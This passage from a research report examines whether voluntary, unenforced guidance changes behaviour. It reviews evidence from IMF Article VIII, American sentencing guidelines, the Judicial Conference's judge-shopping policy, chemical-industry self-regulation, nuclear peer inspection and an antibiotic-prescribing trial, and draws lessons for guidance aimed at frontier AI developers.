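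Von Stein then estimated the decisions to sign and to restrict payments together, allowing an unmeasured trait, such as a government's commitment to open markets, to influence both. On this analysis, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them and had almost no effect after that. Article VIII worked mostly by screening governments. Investors could tell from a signature which governments were reliable, because others would not or could not meet the entry requirements.

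Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. They added that some governments may have lifted restrictions early because they intended to sign, which would make the drop before signature partly an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had considered this explanation and found it hard to reconcile with the rise in restrictions soon after signature, since a government protecting its reputation should not reimpose them.

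Simmons and Hopkins also reran von Stein's model without the correction for unmeasured traits. The estimated effect in the first year rose only from about 10 percentage points to 14, so most of the disagreement came from other statistical choices, especially how each analysis allowed for the time since a country's last restrictions. For their own estimate, they paired between 42 and 47 signatories with non-signatories that had similar economies and had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years. Signatories were 24 points less likely to impose restrictions in the year after signing, but the margin of error ran from 4 to 43 points, so the effect could have been slight or very large.

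Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the dispute in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*. Their model allowed for unmeasured traits, as von Stein's did, but made looser statistical assumptions. They found that both sides were partly right. Signing made signatories about 6 percentage points less likely to have restrictions, and the effect lasted for a decade. States that never signed would have had to change nearly twice as much, which is evidence of screening.

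| Analysis | How it handles selection | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Adjusts for economic conditions | 18 points on average, 27 at the peak |
| Von Stein | Allows for unmeasured traits | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Pairs signatories with similar non-signatories | 24 points in the year after signing |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | Allows for unmeasured traits, with looser assumptions | 6 points on average for signatories |

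The rows measure slightly different things, so the estimates are not strictly comparable. Still, these scholars had three decades of yearly data on more than a hundred states, and an organisation that recorded what each state did. Research on frontier AI covers a few dozen companies at most, over about three years, with no comparable record of what they did.

### Designs that can isolate an effect

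Any study that isolates the effect of guidance has to estimate how many addressees would have complied without it. One method, called "difference in differences", compares changes over time in two groups, only one of which received the guidance. If compliance rises from 40 to 80 per cent among addressees, and from 40 to 55 per cent in a similar group that the guidance did not reach, the second group suggests that compliance among addressees would have risen by 15 points anyway. The estimated effect of the guidance is therefore 40 − 15 = 25 percentage points.

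The design often relies on an accident of timing. The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI tool for writing petitions eleven weeks before it gave the tool to Australians. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) therefore uses Australians as the comparison group without the tool. In that study, the tool changed what people wrote but not what their petitions achieved. Guidance could likewise change conduct without reducing harm.

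The groups can start at different levels, but they must follow the same trend. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied software developers at one company, where those who adopted AI tools early were already far more productive than their colleagues. It therefore compared each developer's output with that developer's own earlier output, and subtracted the change over the same months among people whose AI use had not changed.

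To study sentencing guidelines that judges may ignore, Pfaff compared American states. Frontier AI offers no similar comparison, because an institute that publishes its advice online reaches every developer at once and leaves no group unaffected. Anticipation also makes the effect harder to measure, as Article VIII illustrates. If companies change their behaviour because they know guidance is coming, measurements taken just before publication already include some of its effect.

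Matching, the method Simmons and Hopkins used, replaces the untouched group with outsiders who resemble the members. Studies of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, also compare members with non-members. But the two groups may differ in ways that nobody recorded. Braumoeller and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute over whether telephone calls persuade Americans to vote. One researcher used matching to show that they do. The political scientists who had run the original experiment then used the same method to compare two groups that had received no calls, one that had been on the list to call and one that had not. The difference in turnout should have been zero, but the method produced a gap of 5.6 percentage points.

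Random assignment balances both recorded and unrecorded differences between groups, on average. Von Stein explains this with a drug trial. If people choose whether to take a drug, the sick will take it and the healthy will not, so the drug may appear to make people ill. Doctors instead divide sick patients at random, so that the two groups differ, on average, only in whether they get the drug. An issuer with hundreds of addressees, such as courts or hospitals, could send its guidance to a random half of them a year before the rest.

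A randomised trial with a dozen frontier developers would reveal little. If six received the guidance and complied at a rate of 80 per cent, while the other six complied at 55 per cent, the difference would be one or two companies, which could easily be chance. An issuer also can't assign promises at random, because a promise is informative only if the company chose to make it. It could at most randomise which companies it invites to sign.

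### How scoring can mislead

Even a well-designed study will mislead if it measures compliance badly. Research on AI companies usually measures public disclosure as a substitute for conduct. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), for example, scored signatories on what they had disclosed. On this measure, a company that protects its models well but keeps the details secret, perhaps for good security reasons, scores worse than one that writes at length about modest precautions. Guidance that prompts companies to publish more will therefore appear to have improved their conduct, whether or not it has.

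Vague wording can also make compliance impossible to disprove. If guidance asks a developer to "take safety seriously", almost any company can show that it has done so. Measured compliance would then be close to 100 per cent with or without the guidance, and the measured effect would be close to zero. A stricter reader might decide that nobody complies, and the measured effect would again be zero. Researchers can write their own criteria, as Wang and colleagues did, but the results then depend partly on how they interpreted the text.

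Companies can also change the text of their commitments. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found that 75 per cent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In 64 per cent of material changes, the company's own account of the revision did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. That figure falls to 30 per cent if naming the commitment, or the type of commitment, counts as disclosure. A Claude model did the initial coding, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of it, and no second person coded independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Even if they are inaccurate, revisions make it hard to judge behaviour by compliance, because a developer that promised outside testing before every release can delete the promise, stop the testing and still comply fully with its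 current framework.

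## What do judges do with guidelines they are free to ignore?

Criminal sentencing is one of the best places to measure what unenforced guidance does, because courts record every prison sentence, hundreds of judges handle similar cases, and American states have tried both binding and advisory guidelines.

At the start of the 1970s, American judges could usually choose from a very wide range of sentences. A robber in California could get anything from one year to life, and a parole board later decided the release date. Critics complained that similar offenders received very different sentences depending on the judge, and perhaps on their own race or sex. Minnesota introduced the first sentencing guidelines in 1980, and other states followed. Guidelines recommend a narrower range for each offense. Where they are binding, a judge needs specific reasons to leave the range, and either side can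 appeal. Neither side can appeal because a judge ignored voluntary guidelines.

Whether voluntary sentencing guidelines work became an urgent question in 2004, when the Supreme Court decided *Blakely v. Washington*. A judge in Washington State had sentenced a kidnapper named Blakely to 90 months, although the state's binding range ended at 53, because of facts the judge had found about the crime. The Court held that a jury has to find such facts. Most binding guidelines relied on judges to find them, so about a dozen states needed a replacement, and the simplest was to make the guidelines voluntary. Michael Tonry, a leading scholar of sentencing, had already dismissed voluntary guidelines as having "little or no demonstrable effect".

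### Fourteen states compared

Pfaff (2006) tested that view in *The Continued Vitality of Structured Sentencing Following Blakely*, using the records of about 2.4 million offenders whom 14 states sent to prison between 1989 and 2000.

| Sentencing system | States |
|---|---|
| Adopted voluntary guidelines in the period | Virginia (1995), Missouri (1997) |
| Adopted binding guidelines in the period | Ohio (1996), Michigan (1999) |
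| Voluntary guidelines throughout | Maryland |
| Binding rules throughout | California, Tennessee, Washington |
| No guidelines | Alabama, Illinois, Kentucky, Nevada, Oklahoma, South Carolina |

For each prisoner, Pfaff calculated how far the sentence was from the state's average for that offence in that year. If the average sentence for arson in Virginia was ten years, sentences of three and seventeen years are both seven years away from it. Guidelines that make judges more consistent should shrink this gap. Pfaff tested whether they did with the difference-in-differences design described earlier, using the states that did not change systems as the comparison group.

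The results depend heavily on whether the analysis allows each state to have its own trend. These are the estimated falls in the gap, using all 14 states:

| | Voluntary guidelines | Binding guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crime, ignoring state trends | 35% | 57% |
| Violent crime, allowing for state trends | 9% | 10% to 18% |
| Property crime, ignoring state trends | 21% | 54% |
| Property crime, allowing for state trends | Between a 9% fall and a 2% rise | 13% to 14% |

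Pfaff's abstract leads with the figures that ignore state trends. Even apart from that omission, they are too high, because Pfaff reads percentages directly from a logarithmic model, which is accurate only for small changes. An exact conversion gives about 29 and 44 per cent for violent crime, rather than 35 and 57.

The adjustment matters because no state adopted guidelines at random. A simple comparison understates the effect of guidelines if legislators adopt them when sentencing is becoming more erratic, and overstates it if they adopt them when the problem is already easing. For example, if guidelines cut the gap by ten months, but a state adopts them after the gap has already narrowed by three, the comparison will show an effect of thirteen months. Most of Pfaff's estimates shrank after the adjustment, which suggests that the gap was already closing in some of these states. None of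 the adjusted percentages for voluntary guidelines in the table is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Voluntary guidelines look better if the gap is measured in months. The average gap for violent crime was 36 months. After the adjustment, voluntary guidelines cut it by about seven months and binding ones by three to six. Pfaff concludes that voluntary guidelines can achieve much of what binding ones do. That is possible, but the margin of error around the seven-month estimate includes zero.

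Only two states adopted voluntary guidelines in these years, and they had different results. Once Pfaff allowed for trends, the gap for violent crime fell by 12 to 14 months in Virginia, while the estimates for Missouri ranged from a fall of three months to a rise of two. For property crime, the gap fell by five to six months in Virginia and rose slightly in Missouri. Missouri did better on drug offences, but Pfaff puts little weight on those results because several states rewrote their drug laws or changed how they charged drug offenders when they adopted guidelines. The evidence that voluntary guidelines work therefore comes largely from Virginia.

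Virginia had introduced voluntary guidelines in 1991, but their ranges were so wide that judges could follow them without changing much. In 1995 it narrowed the ranges. The recommended range for a first offender who robbed a home with a gun, without injuring anyone, went from spanning more than ten years to just over three. Pfaff treats 1995 as the year of adoption. In the comparison of the four states that changed systems, using 1991 instead cuts the estimated effect for violent crime from 4.7 months to 0.7, which fits the earlier point about vague wording.

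Virginia also abolished parole at the start of 1995, so judges no longer had to announce long sentences in the expectation that a parole board would shorten them. Pfaff found that sentences in Virginia did become shorter. Shorter sentences tend to differ from one another by fewer months, so the end of parole may account for part of the fall in variation that Pfaff credits to the guidelines.

Pfaff also asked whether guidelines reduced the influence of race and sex. For violent crime, black defendants received sentences about 11 months longer than white defendants. Voluntary guidelines cut this difference by 72 per cent, though this result was not statistically significant, and binding guidelines eliminated it. The records omit criminal histories, which legitimately affect sentences, and Pfaff thinks the estimates probably overstate the effect of both kinds of guideline.

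The prison records also cover only people whom judges sent to prison, so they cannot show whether guidelines affected the choice between prison and probation. They list the offence of conviction, not the original charge. If prosecutors responded to guidelines by charging some defendants with more serious crimes, sentences could look more consistent even though defendants were treated no more equally.

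### Three explanations for following voluntary guidelines

Pfaff's first explanation is that guidelines give judges information. A judge who wants to be consistent may not remember the sentence a similar defendant got last year, or may be in a worse mood today, and a recommended range corrects for both. The range also lets colleagues see which judges sentence outside it and informally disapprove.

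The second explanation is that judges follow voluntary guidelines so that the legislature won't make them binding, as Maryland's legislature once threatened to do. *Blakely* weakened this threat, but a state can still have juries find the facts that justify a longer sentence, or bind judges only when they want to go below the range.

Third, judges' careers may depend on compliance. Virginia's legislature appoints the state's judges and decides whether to keep them, so judges there who ignore its guidelines may be risking their jobs.

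These explanations correspond to the private benefit, the threat of a law and the reputational loss in the inequality for a company deciding whether to follow advice. Training should be enough if judges mainly lack information, but if they respond to threats, the legislature has to be willing to carry them out. Pfaff could not separate the explanations with these data. The contrast between Virginia and Missouri, which elects its trial judges, fits the explanation about careers, but the two states differ in many other ways. Pfaff also warns that Virginia's legislature may have felt comfortable with voluntary guidelines because it already controlled judges' jobs. If so, their success there is weak evidence about what an issuer can achieve without such control.

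### Virginia's 81 per cent

Virginia has some of the most detailed records of compliance with any voluntary guidance. Its sentencing guidelines cover about 95 per cent of felony sentencings. A prosecutor or probation officer completes a worksheet for each case, the judge must state in court that they have reviewed it, and the court clerk sends the signed copy to the state's sentencing commission. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) analyses 17,867 cases from the year to June 2025, excluding worksheets with errors and cases in which the court had deferred its finding. Judges agreed with the guidelines in 81.4 per cent of cases, went below the recommended sentence in 9.6 per cent and went above it in 9.0 per cent.

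Judges' agreement with the guidelines varied by place and offence. It was 90 per cent in the circuit around Radford and 63 per cent in Arlington's, though both had the same guidelines and the same law. It was 87 per cent for fraud and 68 per cent for murder. The commission works hard to make the guidelines easy to use. In the same year it ran 50 training seminars for more than 850 people, and on a typical day its staff answer 25 to 40 questions about completing the worksheets.

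Judges who depart from the guidelines must give a written reason. This is the fourth rung of the ladder of powers described earlier, and a statute imposes the duty even though the guidelines are voluntary. The commission could not identify a reason in 621 departures, or 17 to 19 per cent of them, depending on which of the report's two slightly different totals is used. Maryland only asks for a reason, and according to Pfaff its judges gave one in about a quarter of cases. The figures are more than twenty years apart, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the legal duty matters.

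Judges can easily meet their duty to give a reason for a sentence outside the range. "Judicial discretion" is among the most common reasons for going below it, from which the commission learns little more than that the judge chose to. The most common reason for going either above or below the range is that the judge accepted a plea agreement. Where the method of conviction is known, about 90 per cent of cases ended in a guilty plea, so lawyers who had the guidelines in front of them probably negotiated many of the sentences that the commission records as judges' decisions.

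### How much of the 81 per cent is the guidelines' doing?

Virginia offers an unusual way to estimate how often judges would have chosen the same sentences without the guidelines, because its legislature specified how the commission should calculate the first ranges. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2456* (2025), a proposal to amend the statute, reproduces the method. For each type of offence and criminal record, the commission took the time actually served by people released between 1988 and 1992, increased it by 13.4 per cent, and dropped the longest and shortest quarters. The remaining middle half became the recommended range.

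A range built from the middle half of past sentences will contain about half of future sentences if sentencing practice doesn't change. On that assumption, about 50 per cent of Virginia's sentences would have agreed with the guidelines even if no judge had read them. The guidelines would then have raised agreement by about 31 percentage points.

The agreement rate is this high partly because, in 2021, the state lowered the bottom of the range for defendants who show remorse, accept responsibility or help the authorities. Judges used this option in 17.8 per cent of cases, and just over half of those sentences would otherwise have counted as below the range. Without the option, agreement would have been about 72 per cent.

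Second, the legislature deliberately raised the recommended sentences for violent crimes, and for people with violent records, far above past practice. These higher ranges apply to 24 per cent of cases, and perhaps few of the sentences in those cases would have matched them without the guidelines. The table shows the effect under each assumption.

| Assumption | Agreement observed | Agreement without guidelines | Effect in percentage points |
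|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all cases would have matched anyway | 81% | 50% | 31 |
| The same, leaving out agreement that depends on the 2021 change | 72% | 50% | 22 |
| Half of ordinary cases and no enhanced cases would have matched anyway | 81% | 38% | 43 |

This calculation is rough and could be wrong in either direction. The largest problem is that the ranges are based on time served, which parole boards helped decide, rather than on the sentences judges announced. If judges had kept announcing their old, longer sentences after parole ended, far fewer than half of those sentences would have fallen within the range, which would mean the guidelines had a larger effect than any row of the table shows.

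Other weaknesses in the evidence suggest a smaller effect. The commission has revised the guidelines many times since 1995, and it studies judges' reasons for departing when it does so, so some of today's agreement may exist because the guidelines moved towards the judges. The commission also counts a sentence as agreeing if it is within 5 per cent of the range, and usually if the guidelines recommend probation and the judge orders only the time the defendant has already spent in jail. Under these rules, more than half of cases might have matched without any influence from the guidelines.

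The enhanced cases are the better evidence that the guidelines changed what judges do. The statute raised the midpoints of these ranges by 100 to 500 per cent, so following them meant giving sentences much longer than similar offenders had previously served. Judges followed the guidelines in 77 per cent of these cases, compared with 83 per cent of the rest. In the terms that Downs and colleagues used for treaties, this part of the guidelines was deep, yet judges usually complied. When they did not, they gave a lower sentence in 69 per cent of cases, as one would expect if the guidelines were raising sentences. However, the legislature that chose the increases also decides whether judges keep their jobs.

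The federal courts are a poorer test than Virginia's of what advice achieves on its own. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court struck out the provision that made the federal sentencing guidelines mandatory, making them advisory. But federal judges must still calculate the recommended range, and an appeal court can overturn a sentence it finds unreasonable. Justice Scalia objected in dissent that if appeal courts treated every rejection of the guidelines as unreasonable, the guidelines would be mandatory again. Virginia's statute, by contrast, rules out appeals over a judge's failure to follow the guidelines. A federal judge who stays within the range may be persuaded by it or trying to avoid a reversal, and the compliance rate doesn't show which.

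### The Judicial Conference and judge-shopping

In March 2024, the Judicial Conference tested its influence over federal judges on the question of how courts assign cases. Many of the 94 US federal district courts are split into geographical divisions, and some assign each case to a judge in the division where the plaintiff files it. If a division has only one judge, the plaintiff can choose that judge by filing there, a practice known as judge-shopping.

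The first complaints were about patent cases. In 2021 two senators, a Republican and a Democrat, wrote about their concentration in single-judge divisions, and Chief Justice Roberts called for a study. The dispute intensified when opponents of federal policies used such divisions to seek orders blocking those policies nationwide.

On 12 March 2024 the Judicial Conference approved a policy for lawsuits that seek to block or compel enforcement of a law across a whole state or the whole country. Its official record (Judicial Conference, 2024) states that district courts "should apply district-wide assignment" to these suits, so that any judge in the district might get the case. The press release, U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024), was worded more firmly, announcing that the Conference had "strengthened the policy" and that in such cases "judges would be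 assigned" at random across the district. Two law professors, Anderson and Gugliuzza (2024), put "policy" in quotation marks in the title of their paper, *The Judicial Conference and Its Random Assignment “Policy”*, apparently to question whether it was one.

Two days after the announcement of the policy against judge shopping, a letter on U.S. Senate letterhead reminded David Godbey, chief judge of the Northern District of Texas, that a federal statute governs how district courts assign cases. The next day, the chair of the committee that had proposed the policy sent guidance to every district judge. Van Tatenhove (2024), in *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts*, explained that the policy "should not be viewed as impairing a court's authority or discretion". The attached guidance listed several ways to comply, such as sharing a single-judge division's cases with judges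 from elsewhere in the district. This clarification followed objections from Senate Republicans and some conservative judges, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Texas federal court will not adopt policy against 'judge shopping'*.

The law left the committee little choice but to make its guidance non-binding. Section 331 of the federal judicial code, which establishes the Conference, directs it to send the courts "suggestions and recommendations" for managing their business consistently. The Conference can give binding orders in proceedings over judges' misconduct, but section 137 leaves case assignment to the rules and orders of each district court. If the judges of a district cannot agree on rules, the judicial council of their circuit, a regional body of judges, makes the orders. Circuit councils also have a general power to issue orders for the effective administration of justice. If anyone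 could have imposed random assignment on a district, it would have been its circuit council, not the Conference.

The Northern District of Texas was the obvious place to test the policy. It had 11 active judges and seven divisions, some with only one or two judges, and conservative groups had long filed cases there. On 21 March the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, urged the court to adopt the policy, arguing in a letter published by Senate Democrats that it might apply to only a small number of cases. The judges met on 27 March, and two days later Godbey (2024) replied that the consensus was "not to make any change" to case assignment for the time being. KERA News (2024) reported that the court would not comment on how it had reached the decision.

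Gugliuzza told the Daily Journal, in *Texas judges reject US courts anti judge shopping guidelines*, that the judges described rejecting the guidelines as an ordinary use of their discretion. But Gugliuzza also pointed out that Republican presidents had appointed 10 of the 11 judges, and that Republican politicians and Republican-appointed judges on the Fifth Circuit had complained most loudly about the policy. The Fifth Circuit is the appeal court for Texas and had the power to act.

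Jeremy Fogel, a former federal judge, told the Daily Journal that district courts almost always follow the Conference's guidance. This is his impression, and it doesn't show that the guidance changes what courts do. Most districts already assigned cases at random before the policy. In a 2023 letter to the Texas court, Schumer named the Northern District of New York and the Western District of Missouri as examples, and noted that the Western District of Texas had changed its rules for patent cases filed in Waco in 2022. If those districts comply with the 2024 policy, the policy deserves no credit for it. A fair test would count how many of the districts that still had single-judge divisions in March 2024 changed their rules afterwards, and the best-known of them refused.

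The court put its refusal in a letter that a senator released, so in the inequality the chance of being noticed was close to one. The reputational loss, however, seems to have been small. Judges appointed by Republicans could easily discount the loudest criticism, which came from the leader of the opposing party, and federal judges hold office for life. Random assignment would also have taken some of the district's most important cases away from the judges who were receiving them, whereas a judge who follows a sentencing guideline still decides the case.

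The district was still refusing in September 2026, when KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O’Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* reported that it continued to assign cases by division and that the Justice Department itself was increasingly filing there. A Republican senator has introduced a bill against judge-shopping, but in Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect*, court observers said they did not expect it to make much difference.

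## Does pressure from peers work without penalties?

The Texas judges could discount criticism that came mostly from the other side of politics, but criticism from people who do the same job may be harder to dismiss. Peer pressure works through comparison with others in the same position, or through their disapproval, and an issuer needs no legal power to use it. Chemical companies, nuclear power stations and family doctors have all been subject to it, and public rankings now apply a version of it to AI developers.

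### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands, and the whole chemical industry lost public trust. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Industry polls found that people could not tell one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation.

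The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could satisfy it by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never done so, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It relied on thousands of meetings a year at which members discussed problems and laggards might feel embarrassed.

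Some scholars thought that embarrassment, shared values and the exchange of good practice could replace penalties. Others expected companies to sign up for the sake of their reputation but skimp on the work.

King and Lenox tested these predictions on data from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. American factories that handle large amounts of listed toxic chemicals have to report their releases each year. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and the type of chemicals it made. A plant that emitted more than predicted got a poor score, and a firm's score was an average of its plants' scores.

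They found that the companies that joined were larger and better known than the others, and also polluted more than was typical for their size and sector. This is the opposite of the selection described earlier. A company with a poor record has more to learn from its peers, but it also has more to gain from a membership that makes it look like everyone else.

King and Lenox then compared how fast members and non-members improved. In one model, which allowed for size, visibility and similar traits, members improved more slowly. In another, which compared each company or plant only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The second model's estimate of the programme's effect relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The safest reading is that membership did not speed up improvement.

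The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but members of Responsible Care improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members began improving faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. If so, the comparison understates what it did for the industry. They also note that members may have reported their early emissions more fully than others, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

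### More pollution, fewer accidents

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tackled the selection problem more directly, using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. For companies with several plants, it used the characteristics of the other plants as a factor that made the company more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier version gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might push Dow to join, which would bring all of Dow's plants into the programme, but would not directly make Dow clean up a plant in Louisiana. Any resulting change in Louisiana would then be due to membership.

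On average, plants whose owners had joined raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants whose owners had not. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress.

The method fails if Dow transfers what it learns in New Jersey to Louisiana. The Louisiana plant would then get cleaner for reasons unrelated to the programme, which would make the programme look better than it was, so this flaw could not explain the finding that the programme raised pollution. The estimate for the full sample, which includes companies with only one plant, relies partly on whether a company belonged to the association before the programme began. This is less convincing, because long-standing members may differ from other companies in ways that affect pollution. The earlier version of the paper also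 had a smaller sample and found an increase of only 7 to 9 per cent in pollution per employee, and only in some of its models. It is safer to conclude that the programme didn't reduce pollution than that it raised it by any particular amount.

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66, which would be a fall of about 15 per cent from the same starting point. The larger estimate is hard to accept because they also estimate that membership prevented 5.75 accidents per 100 plants in a narrower group, those involving process safety or breaches of the codes. That is nearly twice the figure for all accidents,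 which is possible only if other accidents rose or the two figures describe different sets of plants.

Even by the smaller estimate, the savings would be about $180 million a year. A programme might reduce accidents but not pollution because an explosion stops production and injures the company's own staff, which gives managers their own reasons to use their peers' safety advice. Explosions also make the news, and after Bhopal every company could expect to share the blame. Routine emissions rarely have these effects.

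### What outside certification changed

Critics blamed the programme's weakness on self-assessment, which the association eventually replaced with independent audits. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, members could volunteer for a review by their peers in 1996. The association announced a new system in 2002, and from 2005 it required independent auditors to certify each member, first by the end of 2007 and then every three years.

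*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members' emissions with those of other chemical plants before and after this change. It found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) did the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

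These results are evidence against the idea that outside checks are enough, though they do not prove that certification did nothing. The auditors mainly checked that a company had a management system for setting and reviewing its own environmental goals, and did not require any particular level of emissions. Certification also came late. By 2002 government rules covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988, so there was less left for a voluntary code to add.

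King was more optimistic in an essay for the Tuck School of Business, crediting the industry with responding to the research by changing the programme's leadership, introducing outside verification and creating a way to discipline members. King also cites later work in which members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. That work appeared in 2005, before most members had gone through certification, so it can't show what certification achieved.

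The association, now the American Chemistry Council, still publishes favourable figures. In *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) it announced that members had cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. The programme's history shows why a comparison with non-members is needed, but the association gave no figure for them.

### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear utilities set up a stricter system, founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (2010) describes how INPO works. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experts from other utilities reviews each plant. The chief executive hears the results in person, and the plant receives a numerical rating. The industry's own insurance company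 considers the rating when it sets premiums. INPO's board consists entirely of utility executives.

INPO's reports are confidential, so the pressure comes from inside the industry. Chief executives meet at conferences, where colleagues question those with problems. "Those CEOs are really challenged by their peers," one utility vice president told Claims Journal (2010). Another nuclear official said that when INPO's head calls, "you call him back immediately". Confidentiality also lets inspectors write bluntly and plant staff admit mistakes without expecting press coverage.

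INPO had to earn this standing. According to slides from a 2011 talk at CSIS, a Washington research institute, some members challenged INPO during its first five years. A review by senior executives then gave it more authority. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants, or delay starting them, until they had fixed safety problems.

The industry's record improved greatly. In the 1980s a typical American reactor produced about 63 per cent of the power it could have produced in a year, and by 2010 the figure was 91 per cent. Automatic shutdowns at the average reactor fell from about seven a year to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation fell by a factor of six. But these figures come from INPO's head, and they compare the industry only with its own past. Every American nuclear utility is a member, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran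 and Finger gave this as one reason to study the chemical industry instead, and noted that in other concentrated industries nearly every firm adopts such a programme at the same time.

The fullest account is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the industry's own explanation, that an accident at one plant would threaten every other. According to King and Lenox, Rees thought nuclear power differed from chemicals because fewer companies operated nuclear plants and regulation limited competition between them, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less. The nuclear industry also had a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant.

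### Three years of warnings at Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, was a test of what INPO could do when a member would not follow its advice. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the history in a January 1988 letter to the company's board. A senior executive at the company later forwarded the letter to the regulator (Austin 1988).

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that a plant's performance was declining and told the company's two top executives. The inspectors returned a year later, earlier than scheduled, and put the plant in the lowest category. Pate wrote to the chief executive that the plant's standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were defensive. A follow-up visit and a private meeting followed in the spring of 1986, and by that autumn the plant had moved up one category.

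On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from General Electric engineers, not from INPO. The utility had hired the engineers to make the control room more professional, and they had already complained to its managers without success. When the utility interviewed staff, some described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one recalled a time when everyone there was asleep.

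The company then asked INPO to form an industry panel to advise on its recovery, but sent its plan to the regulator without a proper review by the panel. In September 1987 INPO put the plant back in the lowest category. Pate wrote to the board, blaming the company's senior management and complaining that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters had been held accountable for the failure. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

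Less than three weeks later, Austin told the regulator that management accepted "full responsibility" and was looking outside the company for someone to lead its nuclear operations. Austin also wrote that Pate's letter raised no new substantive issues. By then the plant had been closed for ten months, so the letter cannot be the only reason for the change of tone.

The Peach Bottom case suggests that INPO was good at finding problems but much weaker at making an unwilling company fix them. Its warnings began more than two years before the shutdown and reached the right people. The insurer had also arranged in 1984 to receive every evaluation of the company's plants, so a link to insurance was not enough either. The company gave way only after a regulator closed the plant and INPO bypassed the executives to reach people who could hurt them financially or remove them from their jobs.

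It is unclear whether INPO's methods will work on companies that do not yet feel part of the industry. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several start-ups developing new reactors hesitate to join. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme, only one took part in INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Scott Morris, a former official at the regulator, said that newcomers have not yet seen the savings that established operators get from fewer shutdowns, and tend to think of INPO as more red tape. Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, thought it too early to commit before it knew how the regulator would oversee small reactors. Insurers may change some minds, because they use INPO's practices to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

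### A letter to doctors who prescribe too much

The best evidence that comparison alone can change behaviour comes from medicine. England's Chief Medical Officer wrote to general practices with high rates of antibiotic prescribing, telling them that most practices in their area prescribed less. Overuse helps bacteria become resistant, but doctors feel that risk much less directly than the pressure from a patient who wants antibiotics. *Prevention of antibiotic resistance* cites a finding that nine in ten general practitioners feel this pressure.

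Hallsworth and colleagues, who published the trial in 2016, chose at random which practices received the letter. *Prevention of antibiotic resistance* reports that the trial included 1,581 high prescribers, and that those who received the feedback issued significantly fewer prescriptions. The fall was about 3 per cent, or about 30 prescriptions for a practice that would have issued 1,000.

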